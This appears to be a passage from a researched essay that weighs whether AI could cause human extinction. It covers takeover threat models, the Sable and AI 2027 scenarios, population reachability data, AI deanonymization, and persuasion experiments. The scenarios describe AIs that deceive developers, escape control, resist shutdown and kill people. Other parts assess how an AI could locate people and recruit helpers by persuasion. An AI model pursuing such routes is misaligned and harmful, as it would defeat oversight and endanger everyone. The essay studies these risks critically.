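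Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. But he opposes shutting down AI development, because he doesn't think people should give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He instead favors reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research, which make sense whether or not AI is the threat. His case against a shutdown depends on how he weighs benefits against risks, and the scenarios don't support or undermine it.

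### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, answered a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It argued that the researchers had tried to predict what something vastly smarter than them would do.

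This is a fair objection to any general conclusion that AI can't kill everyone, but it doesn't undermine RAND's individual results. If nuclear war would leave survivors, a superintelligence with the same warheads would have to do something else as well to kill everyone. One reader asked the Observatory to name a method that RAND had missed. The question is reasonable, but a poor answer wouldn't prove much, since the Observatory is worried about methods that nobody has thought of.

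The Observatory's main objection is that conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. The Netherlands, with a population of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which the Observatory says killed 1,150 people. An AI could likewise take control by showing its strength and destroying people's ability to resist, by manipulating their beliefs, or by hiring them with stolen money. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". In the discussion below the article, the Observatory adds that the AI would not need to hurry, because it could have billions of years.

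The argument changes what an AI would need, as the table shows.

| RAND's requirement | If people are still in charge | If an AI has already taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Objective to cause extinction | Necessary, unless people die as a side effect | Necessary, unless people die as a side effect |
| Control of physical systems | The AI has to gain it without being stopped | The AI already has much of it |
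| Persuasion and concealment | Necessary until nobody can stop the attack | Mostly unnecessary |
| Carrying on without humans | Necessary before its human maintainers die | Still necessary, but it has time to build the machines |

A takeover therefore makes three of the four requirements much easier to meet. Deliberate warming, for instance, looks difficult mainly because people would notice and intervene. They could do little to stop it if an AI controlled the factories and the armed forces.

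The top row stays the same, and the Observatory says little about it. Its sentence about extinction after a loss of control includes the words "if desired". It explains how an AI could gain the power to kill everyone but leaves open why the AI would use that power. Conquerors, like coup leaders, usually want living subjects. The Dutch surrendered partly because they expected most of the population to survive an occupation, and most of it did.

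The same occupation also shows what an occupier in control can do when it wants to kill. About 140,000 Jews lived in the Netherlands in 1940, and the Nazis, helped by thorough population registers, murdered roughly three-quarters of them. Most of those who went into hiding survived, although the occupiers had years to look for them. But the survivors depended on neighbours whom the Nazis were not trying to exterminate and on an Allied victory, and people hiding from an AI that wanted everyone dead could not count on either.

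One reader accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that could kill everyone. The reader was right, but the Observatory's question is also worth asking. RAND asked whether an attack could succeed, while the Observatory asked what an AI could do after it had taken control. Both answers can be right, because exterminating humanity may be very hard while humans run the world and much easier once they don't. RAND has studied loss of control separately in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to it or on the best warning signs.

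The Observatory doesn't give enough support for the claim about unlimited time. Over a billion years, an AI's equipment could fail, its copies could come into conflict, or its goals could change. The claim depends on the AI remaining stable enough to keep control permanently, which no government in history has come close to doing.

### Two stories of extinction

Much of the debate lacks even RAND's level of detail. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that people mostly describe the risk of extinction vaguely, without concrete steps from present systems to catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, admitted it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Two well-known narratives are attempts to do so.

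Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable works out that its goals differ from its developers', gets copies of itself out of their control, and acquires money and human helpers. Later it causes a pandemic that weakens humanity without destroying the economy, and the survivors turn to AI for treatments and to robots for labour. Sable keeps people alive until its machines can replace them. It then uses the Earth for its own purposes, and the last people die.

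*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a longer story with dates, forecasts and two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops an AI called Agent-4 that wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most humans care about those of insects. OpenBrain's researchers discover that it has been lying to them, and the company must choose between slowing down and racing on against a Chinese rival. Humanity survives in the ending where the company slows down.

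In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain carries on, and an AI called Consensus-1 eventually gains enormous power. By then the political institutions are so thoroughly captured that most people wouldn't resist, and trust in the AI grows with every week without treachery. For about three months in 2030, Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around people. Then it decides that people are in the way and attacks with biological weapons, which kill most of them within hours. Drones kill the survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines". Robots scan the victims' brains in case the AI wants to study or revive them.

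Both stories follow the Observatory's order of events, in which control or dependence comes before extinction. They also meet RAND's requirement that the AI be able to manage without people. Neither AI hates anyone. Sable kills the last survivors by making the planet uninhabitable, so it doesn't need to look for them, while Consensus-1 hunts them down. That makes *AI 2027* the clearest published illustration of the argument that AI could reach everyone.

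The story only illustrates how extinction might happen. It gives half a sentence to drones killing the remaining humans, although this step includes most of what makes extinction harder than mass death. A submarine crew would have to return for food within months, so an AI that held every port might only need to wait. Waiting wouldn't work on people who had never depended on ports, and the story doesn't describe how drones would find all of them. It also doesn't explain why Consensus-1 would hunt down a few isolated survivors who would hardly interfere with its solar panels.

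Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputes an earlier step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the leading AI in the story becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet cancer is cured by 2029 in the same story, and a world capable of that could presumably also clean its indoor air, detect unfamiliar pathogens early and strengthen people's immune systems. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and better immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. That would be about enough to stop even measles from spreading. He expects the attack to fail at least partly, and thinks the prospect of partial failure might deter an AI from trying.

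Buterin says his argument depends on local authorities that the AI doesn't control running physical security, on the AI being unable to hack all their defences at once, and on it not controlling information so completely that nobody sees a reason to prepare. In the race ending, most of these conditions have already failed before the attack begins. His reply therefore gives more reason to doubt that the takeover would go so smoothly than to hope that people could survive after losing control. Deterrence would also be weak by then, because an AI that faced no effective retaliation could try again if its first attack failed.

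### What a detailed story can show

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as their best guess. They wrote it by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", without aiming at a particular ending, and then scrapped it and started again. This is a sensible way to find hidden difficulties, because writing the story month by month forces them to explain details that a general claim that an AI would "take over" can leave out, such as who maintains its computers.

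If every step in such a story is possible, it refutes the claim that extinction by AI is inconceivable. Critics who dismiss the subject as science fiction should therefore have to identify the step that fails. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity company SentinelOne told the Associated Press that these arguments appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking", which may be true but doesn't show which step is wrong.

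A scenario can't show that its ending is likely. Each uncertain detail makes the whole scenario less probable, even as it makes the scenario easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, which cannot be right, because a break after an invasion is only one of the ways a break could happen.

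Extinction can be likely even if one story of how it happens is unlikely, because people could die out in many other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a chess game between an amateur and Stockfish, a leading chess program. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves, but it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win. They regard Sable's story as one possible path to extinction, and they are much more confident in its ending than in the particular events that lead there.

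The comparison with Stockfish works only if the AI's advantage in intelligence is enough to decide the outcome. People are confident in Stockfish because it has won a vast number of games from an equal starting position. An ordinary club player who started with a queen and two rooks more than Stockfish would probably win, and humanity starts with nearly all the pieces. Stockfish also wins by trapping one king, often while many of the opponent's other pieces are still on the board. That is a good model of a takeover, but to cause extinction an AI would have to do the equivalent of capturing all the other pieces too, including every pawn.

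## Population data: how many people can be located and contacted

To kill everyone, an AI would have to reach even people who have no phone or address and don't want to be found. Population figures show how many people can be contacted today by ordinary means and who the rest are, but not whether an AI could reach everyone.

### People online and offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026. They make up 76 per cent of the world's population, and 2 billion people remain offline, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). In 2005, a little over 1 billion people were online, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). The 6.3 billion include people who rarely go online, because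 ITU usually counts anyone who has used the internet in the past three months.

Most offline people live in low- and middle-income countries, according to ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025). In the countryside, 63 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 82 per cent in towns and cities.

| | World | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | 76% | 93% | 32% |
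| Own a mobile phone (aged 10 and over) | 84% | over 95% | 57% |
| Live within reach of a 5G network | 59% | 86% | 4% |

About 97 per cent of people live within range of at least a 3G network. But Bika (2026), in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*, points out that a signal is of little use to someone who can't afford a smartphone or data.

The other 3 per cent are about 250 million people. That is 50,000 times the 5,000-survivor threshold for extinction, so an AI that could reach only people with a mobile signal would fall far short of reaching everyone. But most of these people are not hiding. They go to markets and clinics, and many have relatives in town.

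About one person in seven uses ChatGPT each week. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts its weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. It had 100 million in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google and Meta each report a billion or more monthly users for their assistants. These totals can't be added to ChatGPT's because many people use more than one assistant and, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes, monthly and weekly figures are not comparable.

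An AI would not automatically be able to contact everyone who uses its developer's products. A chatbot mostly answers people who write to it, through servers that the developer controls. A copy that escaped to other computers would lose that connection and have to email or phone people as a stranger. Personal agents give an AI more opportunity to start a conversation. Mediasat describes OpenAI's "dots" as always-on agents that monitor a user's connected email and calendars and bring up changes unprompted.

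### Reaching offline people through others

People without a phone aren't necessarily unreachable, because they often live with someone who has one. In low-income countries, 43 per cent of people aged ten or over don't own a mobile phone. If ownership were independent within households, only about 3 per cent of households with four people in that age group would have no phone. The true share is probably higher, because poverty and poor coverage affect whole households at once.

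However, people don't always pass messages on. In an experiment that Peter Dodds, Roby Muhamad and Duncan Watts published in 2003, volunteers tried to get an email to one of 18 strangers in 13 countries by forwarding it to people they knew. Only 384 of 24,163 chains reached their target, mostly because somebody didn't bother to forward the email.

Offering payment helps locate people. In the Tag Challenge, a 2012 contest, teams had twelve hours to find five people in five American and European cities, using a photograph of each. The winning team offered money for finding the targets and for recruiting other searchers, and it found three. An AI could spend more and search for longer, but the targets were in public places in large cities that day, which are about the easiest conditions for such a search.

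### What AI adds to locating people

Language models make it much cheaper to work out who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly named 226 of them (67 per cent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

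All 338 had publicly linked their forum accounts to their professional profiles, which let the researchers check the answers. Lermen and colleagues warn that such people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. In a more realistic test, the agents worked from partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists and seem to have identified 9 of them. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves and could not fully verify them.

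Finding one person among many is harder, but the success rate fell slowly as the pool of accounts grew. A second system tried to match 987 professional profiles to forum accounts. With nine in ten of its matches correct, it found about 68 per cent of the people among 1,000 accounts and 55 per cent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project 27 per cent for a pool of 100 million, far larger than any they tested.

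The system's success also depended on how much people had revealed. When it matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, it found 3 per cent of those whose two sets of posts had only one film in common, but 48 per cent of those with ten or more in common. Such a system cannot match someone who has never posted anything, unless other people have written about them.

Photographs can reveal where someone is. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models reached 61 per cent accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media but did poorly on generic street scenes. *GeoShield* (2025) cites another evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 model identified locations to street level in 60 per cent of cases.

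*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that many models located Google Street View images with a median error below 300 kilometres. This is impressive for a guess from a single picture, but a circle with that radius covers more area than the United Kingdom. Street View covers roads that a camera car has driven along, so a good result there is weak evidence that a model could help find people in a roadless forest.

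All of these experiments used material that people had put online or that a company had recorded. They are good evidence that AI can find connected people faster and more cheaply, but very weak evidence about the people most likely to be the last survivors.

### People outside ordinary contact

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. The organisation, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, uses "uncontacted" for peoples who avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. Its total would be higher if every country counted separate groups as Brazil does. EBSCO's *Uncontacted peoples* (2025) gives a range of 100 to 200 groups and adds that researchers don't know how many people belong to them.

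The groups differ greatly in size. About 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, while the Piripkura in Brazil have three known survivors. If we assume an average of 50 members per group, the total would be about 10,000.

Outsiders have located some uncontacted groups. Brazilian officials have photographed some from the air, and Robert Walker, Marcus Hamilton and Aaron Groth used satellite images in 2014 to study five isolated villages near the border between Brazil and Peru. Other groups are much harder to locate. Survival International accepts hunting trails and abandoned houses as evidence that a group exists, but these show only where people have been. Many groups move when they hear outsiders coming, and people who have since left the forest describe hearing chainsaws from far away.

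Neighbours provide some indirect contact. Some Yine villages in Peru keep gardens at their edges where the uncontacted Mashco Piro can take food. The Huni Kuin in Brazil built a house between two rivers where they leave tools, pans and bananas. An AI that won over these neighbours might be able to leave objects for an uncontacted group, but explaining anything to the group would be much harder.

Polar stations and submarines are remote, but their occupants depend on communication and supplies from outside, as do the inhabitants of many remote islands. Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, is more than 2,000 kilometres from the nearest inhabited land, yet it has satellite internet.

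| Group | Approximate number | Contact with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants of Tristan da Cunha | 240 | Satellite links and a few ships a year |
| Winter staff of Antarctic stations | 1,000 | Satellite links |
| Crews of missile submarines on patrol | 2,000, assuming fifteen crews of 135 | Radio, mostly one-way |
| Uncontacted peoples | 10,000, assuming 50 in each of 196 groups | Occasional, often through neighbours |
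| People beyond 3G coverage | 250 million | Visitors, relatives, broadcasts |

Remote farmers and herders are a bigger obstacle to extinction than people in bunkers and submarines, which *AI 2027* mentions as the last hiding places. There are far more farmers and herders, they live in families, and many can grow or find their own food. Submarine crews and polar staff are nearly all adults, and most submariners are men, so they would struggle to found a population even if nobody pursued them.

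### How many survivors would be enough

Published estimates of the minimum viable population vary by a factor of several hundred, largely because researchers mean different things by "viable".

In *Computing the Minimal Crew for a Multi-Generational Space Travel Towards Proxima Centauri b* (2018), Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi gave one of the lowest figures. In their simulations, a starting crew of 98 people was enough to sustain a population for 6,300 years. But scattered survivors of a catastrophe would not have the strict rules that governed who on the ship could have children and when, or the ship's guaranteed supplies.

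The anthropologist Cameron Smith also considered an interstellar voyage, but he wanted the travellers to stay healthy for five generations and to have a margin for disasters. His *Estimation of a Genetically Viable Population for Multigenerational Interstellar Voyaging* (2014) gives a range of 14,000 to 44,000 people. Lochran Traill, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook reviewed thirty years of estimates for 212 species in *Minimum Viable Population Size* (2007) and found a median of about 4,200 individuals, which is close to Vermeer's judgement that a few thousand people could revive humanity.

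The families of Tristan da Cunha descend mainly from about fifteen people who settled there in the nineteenth century, which is some evidence that a small group can found a lasting population. But the islanders traded with passing ships and could leave or take in newcomers, so their example doesn't show that fifteen people could restart the species alone.

On these estimates, hardly any single uncontacted group is large enough to be safe by itself. All of them together might exceed Traill and colleagues' median but would probably fall below Smith's range. Adding them together is also misleading, because groups as far apart as the Sentinelese in the Bay of Bengal and those in the Amazon can't intermarry. Even if an AI killed 99.9 per cent of the 250 million people beyond 3G coverage, 250,000 would remain, several times Smith's highest figure. Whether they could recover would depend on how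 scattered they were and whether they could still grow food.

### Censuses and vaccination campaigns

Governments and health agencies have long tried to reach everyone, and their results are a rough check on the claim that an AI could. They did not collect these figures to test that claim, so the comparison is only an analogy.

The United States Census Bureau estimated that its 2020 census omitted 18.8 million people, nearly 6 per cent of the population, although double counting and statistical adjustments offset most of these omissions in the total. South Africa's statistical office estimated that its 2022 census missed about 31 per cent of the population. In 2011, Indian census officials recorded 15 people on North Sentinel Island by counting those they could see from a distance. Most estimates of the island's population are several times higher.

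Population maps can also undercount people. In a 2025 paper, Josias Láng-Ritter and colleagues compared five global population maps with records of people who had to move for 307 dams in 35 countries. They reported that the maps had underestimated the rural population in those areas by 53 to 84 per cent. Dams tend to be in river valleys, so the error may be smaller elsewhere, but an AI that relied on such maps would start its search with many people missing from its data.

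The World Health Organization and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimate that 14.3 million infants, about one in nine, received no dose of the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2024. Many of them live in countries at war or with weak governments, where health workers can't travel safely.

These numbers could easily understate what an AI could do. Vaccination teams need parents' consent, trained staff and refrigerated supplies. A child who misses a vaccine may live beside a main road with parents who own phones, and the local clinic may know where the family lives. Someone missed by a census may still have a bank account. An AI could send messages without anyone's consent, and it might need far fewer people to do its work.

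But the comparison can also overstate how many people an AI could find. Most parents want their children vaccinated, and few people move house to avoid a census. Someone who knew an AI was hunting them would try much harder not to be found.

The eradication of smallpox is the best example of a search that eventually missed nothing. Health workers in India went from house to house looking for cases, and the world's last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign only had to find people with a conspicuous rash, vaccinate those around them, and persuade communities to report new cases. A hostile search for every human being would have to find healthy people too, without that cooperation.

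### From finding people to harming them

It is already possible to contact most people, but not everyone, and even an AI that found someone might be unable to influence them. The Shompen, who live on Great Nicobar in the Indian Ocean, keep separate houses where people returning from contact with outsiders can quarantine. In 1990, an official team reached these houses, but the Shompen threw spears to keep the team from the main camp, about 50 metres further on.

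Harm doesn't require persuasion, though. According to Survival International, disease has typically killed more than 80 per cent of newly contacted Indigenous people in the Brazilian Amazon. It also warns that almost half of the world's uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years, mainly because of logging, mining and other incursions on their land. Most of the people responsible want timber or minerals and aren't particularly interested in finding anyone. These cases are better evidence that an expanding industry can destroy remote communities as a side effect than that an AI could find every person on Earth.

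## Experiments on AI persuasion

An AI that could contact nearly everyone would still have to influence them, and RAND lists persuasion among the four capabilities an AI would need to cause extinction. In most experiments on how well current systems persuade people in conversation, participants rate a statement from 0 to 100, exchange typed messages with an AI, and then rate the statement again. Many experiments also have a control group that chats about something unrelated, and the effect is the difference in points between the two groups' ratings. None of the experiments described here asked anyone to help an AI do harm, so they are evidence about persuasion in general.

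### Debaters and canvassers

The hardest test so far compared AI with people who persuade others competitively or professionally. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or to an AI such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

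The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, 6.0 points more than the debaters did. Some debaters then used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but they still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

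The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI looks more like a well-read and extremely fast debater than like the superhuman manipulator Yudkowsky described, who wins by understanding people better than they understand themselves. However, an AI would still have this advantage in speed outside the laboratory.

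The result was much closer in an older study, *This House Debates AI*, in which the language model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 per cent of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters and came sixth out of 21. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the older study tested a weaker model and had independent raters judge who won, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether the other person in the conversation changed their mind.

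In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

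Canvassers usually work face to face, so when they had to type, they couldn't use their voices or physical presence. People also find it easy to give up a pound they received minutes earlier. The result shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher, but only when doing it costs them almost nothing.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), examined which features of an AI make it persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The average effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message from the same model moved people considerably less than a conversation did.

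The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training their developer gave them after the initial phase were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. In the most successful method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. Efforts to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it would therefore have to cover small models too.

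Of eight prompting strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the person's own moral values did no better than the simple instruction. No method of tailoring arguments to the individual added as much as one point. This is evidence against the common fear that an AI could control people by learning their secrets, although the models had only a short questionnaire about each person rather than years of private messages.

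Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the prompt told it to use facts. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors may only be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent its evidence did not make it more persuasive.

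### Conspiracy beliefs

Much of the interest in AI persuasion began with an experiment on people who believed conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists had thought almost impossible to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, even among people who had held the theory firmly.

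*Science*, which had published the paper, issued a warning about it in 2026, after Costello and colleagues reported errors in their public data and in how they had applied their screening rules. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that no conclusion would change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent, so the main finding looks sound.

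*Just the Facts* (2026) later tested why the method works. The effect persisted when the AI disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when its replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

The AI also had some success against theories about very recent events, when few facts were available. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, researchers recruited 1,514 Americans after an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Talking with the chatbot for about seven minutes lowered their confidence in conspiracy theories about those events by around seven points. With little evidence to cite, the chatbot mostly warned people against jumping to conclusions.

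These experiments used AI to correct false beliefs, but an unfriendly AI would more likely want to create them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o complied almost as readily and had similar effects.

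Two safeguards helped. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Neither would help much against an AI that was deliberately deceiving people and was no longer under its developer's control.

### How long the effects last

Several of the teams contacted participants again.

| What the AI tried to change | Time until the follow-up | What remained |
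|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, 2025 study | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent of the effect |
| Conspiracy beliefs, 2024 study | 2 months | A clear effect |
| Policy opinions, 2026 study | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points out of 12.9 |
| Donations, 2026 study | About 4½ months | No detectable effect |

The human persuaders in the 2026 study did no better, since their effect on opinions had become undetectable. The evidence of a lasting change is mixed for the theories about recent events. When a second attempt on Trump's life followed two months after the first, participants who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) calls the evidence for this kind of carry-over much weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect. Nobody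 knows how long the beliefs that Costello and colleagues deliberately created would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them before participants left.

The fading of the effect would be a serious problem for an AI that needed millions of people to stay loyal for years, but less of a problem for one that needed somebody to rent a server the same day. An AI could also keep talking to the same person, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

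### From agreeing to acting

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

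The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI mix all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

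That last result is more relevant to recruiting helpers than any average shift in opinion. It suggests that an AI would have more success finding people who already sympathized with its goals than converting its opponents. But participants decided right after the conversation whether to sign, and signing takes a minute and carries little risk. The experiment doesn't show that the same people would commit a crime or keep a secret for a cause.

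### An average shift is not control

An effect of 10 points could come from everyone moving by 10 points, or from a few people changing their minds completely while the rest stay where they were, so it does not mean that an AI can make one person in ten do what it wants. In the experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, only 7 per cent of the people whom the AI urged towards a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 16 per cent of those whom it urged away from one. Even in the 2024 experiment, most people still believed the theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

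The setting also favoured the persuader. Participants had agreed to take part, were paid and read what the AI wrote. In ordinary life they could close the window. According to NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*, Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon, who wrote a commentary on the 2024 paper, saw this as an important limit on the AI's usefulness because people with entrenched beliefs might never start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about mass persuasion, where the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

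These experiments therefore give very little support to the claim that an AI could influence every person. A method that persuaded 99 per cent of humanity would be far more powerful than anything researchers have measured, and it would still leave about 82 million people unconvinced.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. If listeners had usually lost out by believing what others told them, he reasons, they would have evolved to stop listening, and human communication would have collapsed. People instead evolved what he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the reasons for it, and keep track of who has been reliable.

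Mercier finds that propagandists, advertisers and preachers mostly fail when they try to change minds, and do best when they tell people what they already want to hear. For example, in 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American general elections, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on people's choice of candidate.

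He also argues that many false beliefs spread because people risk so little by holding them. Many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child abuse ring, but hardly any of them acted as if they really thought children were in danger. One exception was a man who went to the restaurant and fired a rifle inside.

The AI experiments partly support Mercier. Opinions changed mostly because of facts and arguments, as one would expect if people listen to reasons. But vigilance should also make true claims more persuasive than false ones, and the evidence for this is weaker. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

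Nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Human vigilance developed among speakers who had limited knowledge and reputations to lose, and it may work poorly against a stranger who can keep producing plausible evidence. Mercier could fairly reply that people had little reason to be careful about a policy they couldn't affect, and none of these experiments raised the stakes high enough to test that. His argument is strong against the idea that an AI could control all of humanity through persuasion, but much weaker against the possibility that it could deceive some people some of the time, which he doesn't deny.

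### When messages compete

People seldom hear only one side of an issue. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported experiments that gave participants competing arguments. Opposing arguments of similar strength tended to cancel out, while a strong argument usually had more influence than a weak one.

The closest evidence for AI comes from Costello and colleagues, who corrected participants they had misled. A second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. This is encouraging, but the two sides were not on equal terms, because the correction came second and participants knew by then that the first AI had deceived them.

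Competition would protect people best if many AI systems with different aims, along with journalists, friends and officials, could reach them. It would do little for someone who got most of their information from a single assistant, or for anyone after a takeover in which one AI controlled communications. Even before a takeover, an AI seeking help with one job could talk to each person privately without having to win a public argument, and nobody else would know there was a claim to rebut.

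### A few helpers among a billion users

The weaker version of the reach argument requires only that an AI find some helpers. If it could get one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users to help, it would have 1,200 helpers. That rate is only an illustration, and no experiment has measured anything like it.

A small average effect can greatly increase the number of people at the extreme, so an effect of a few points is not necessarily reassuring. Suppose that willingness to help follows a bell curve and that only one person in a million is willing enough to act. If a conversation made everyone more willing by half a standard deviation, about 11 people in a million would pass the same threshold, and the number of helpers would rise from 1,200 to nearly 13,000. This calculation is only an illustration, since the far end of a real population may not follow a bell curve, and the people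 there may not respond as the average person does.

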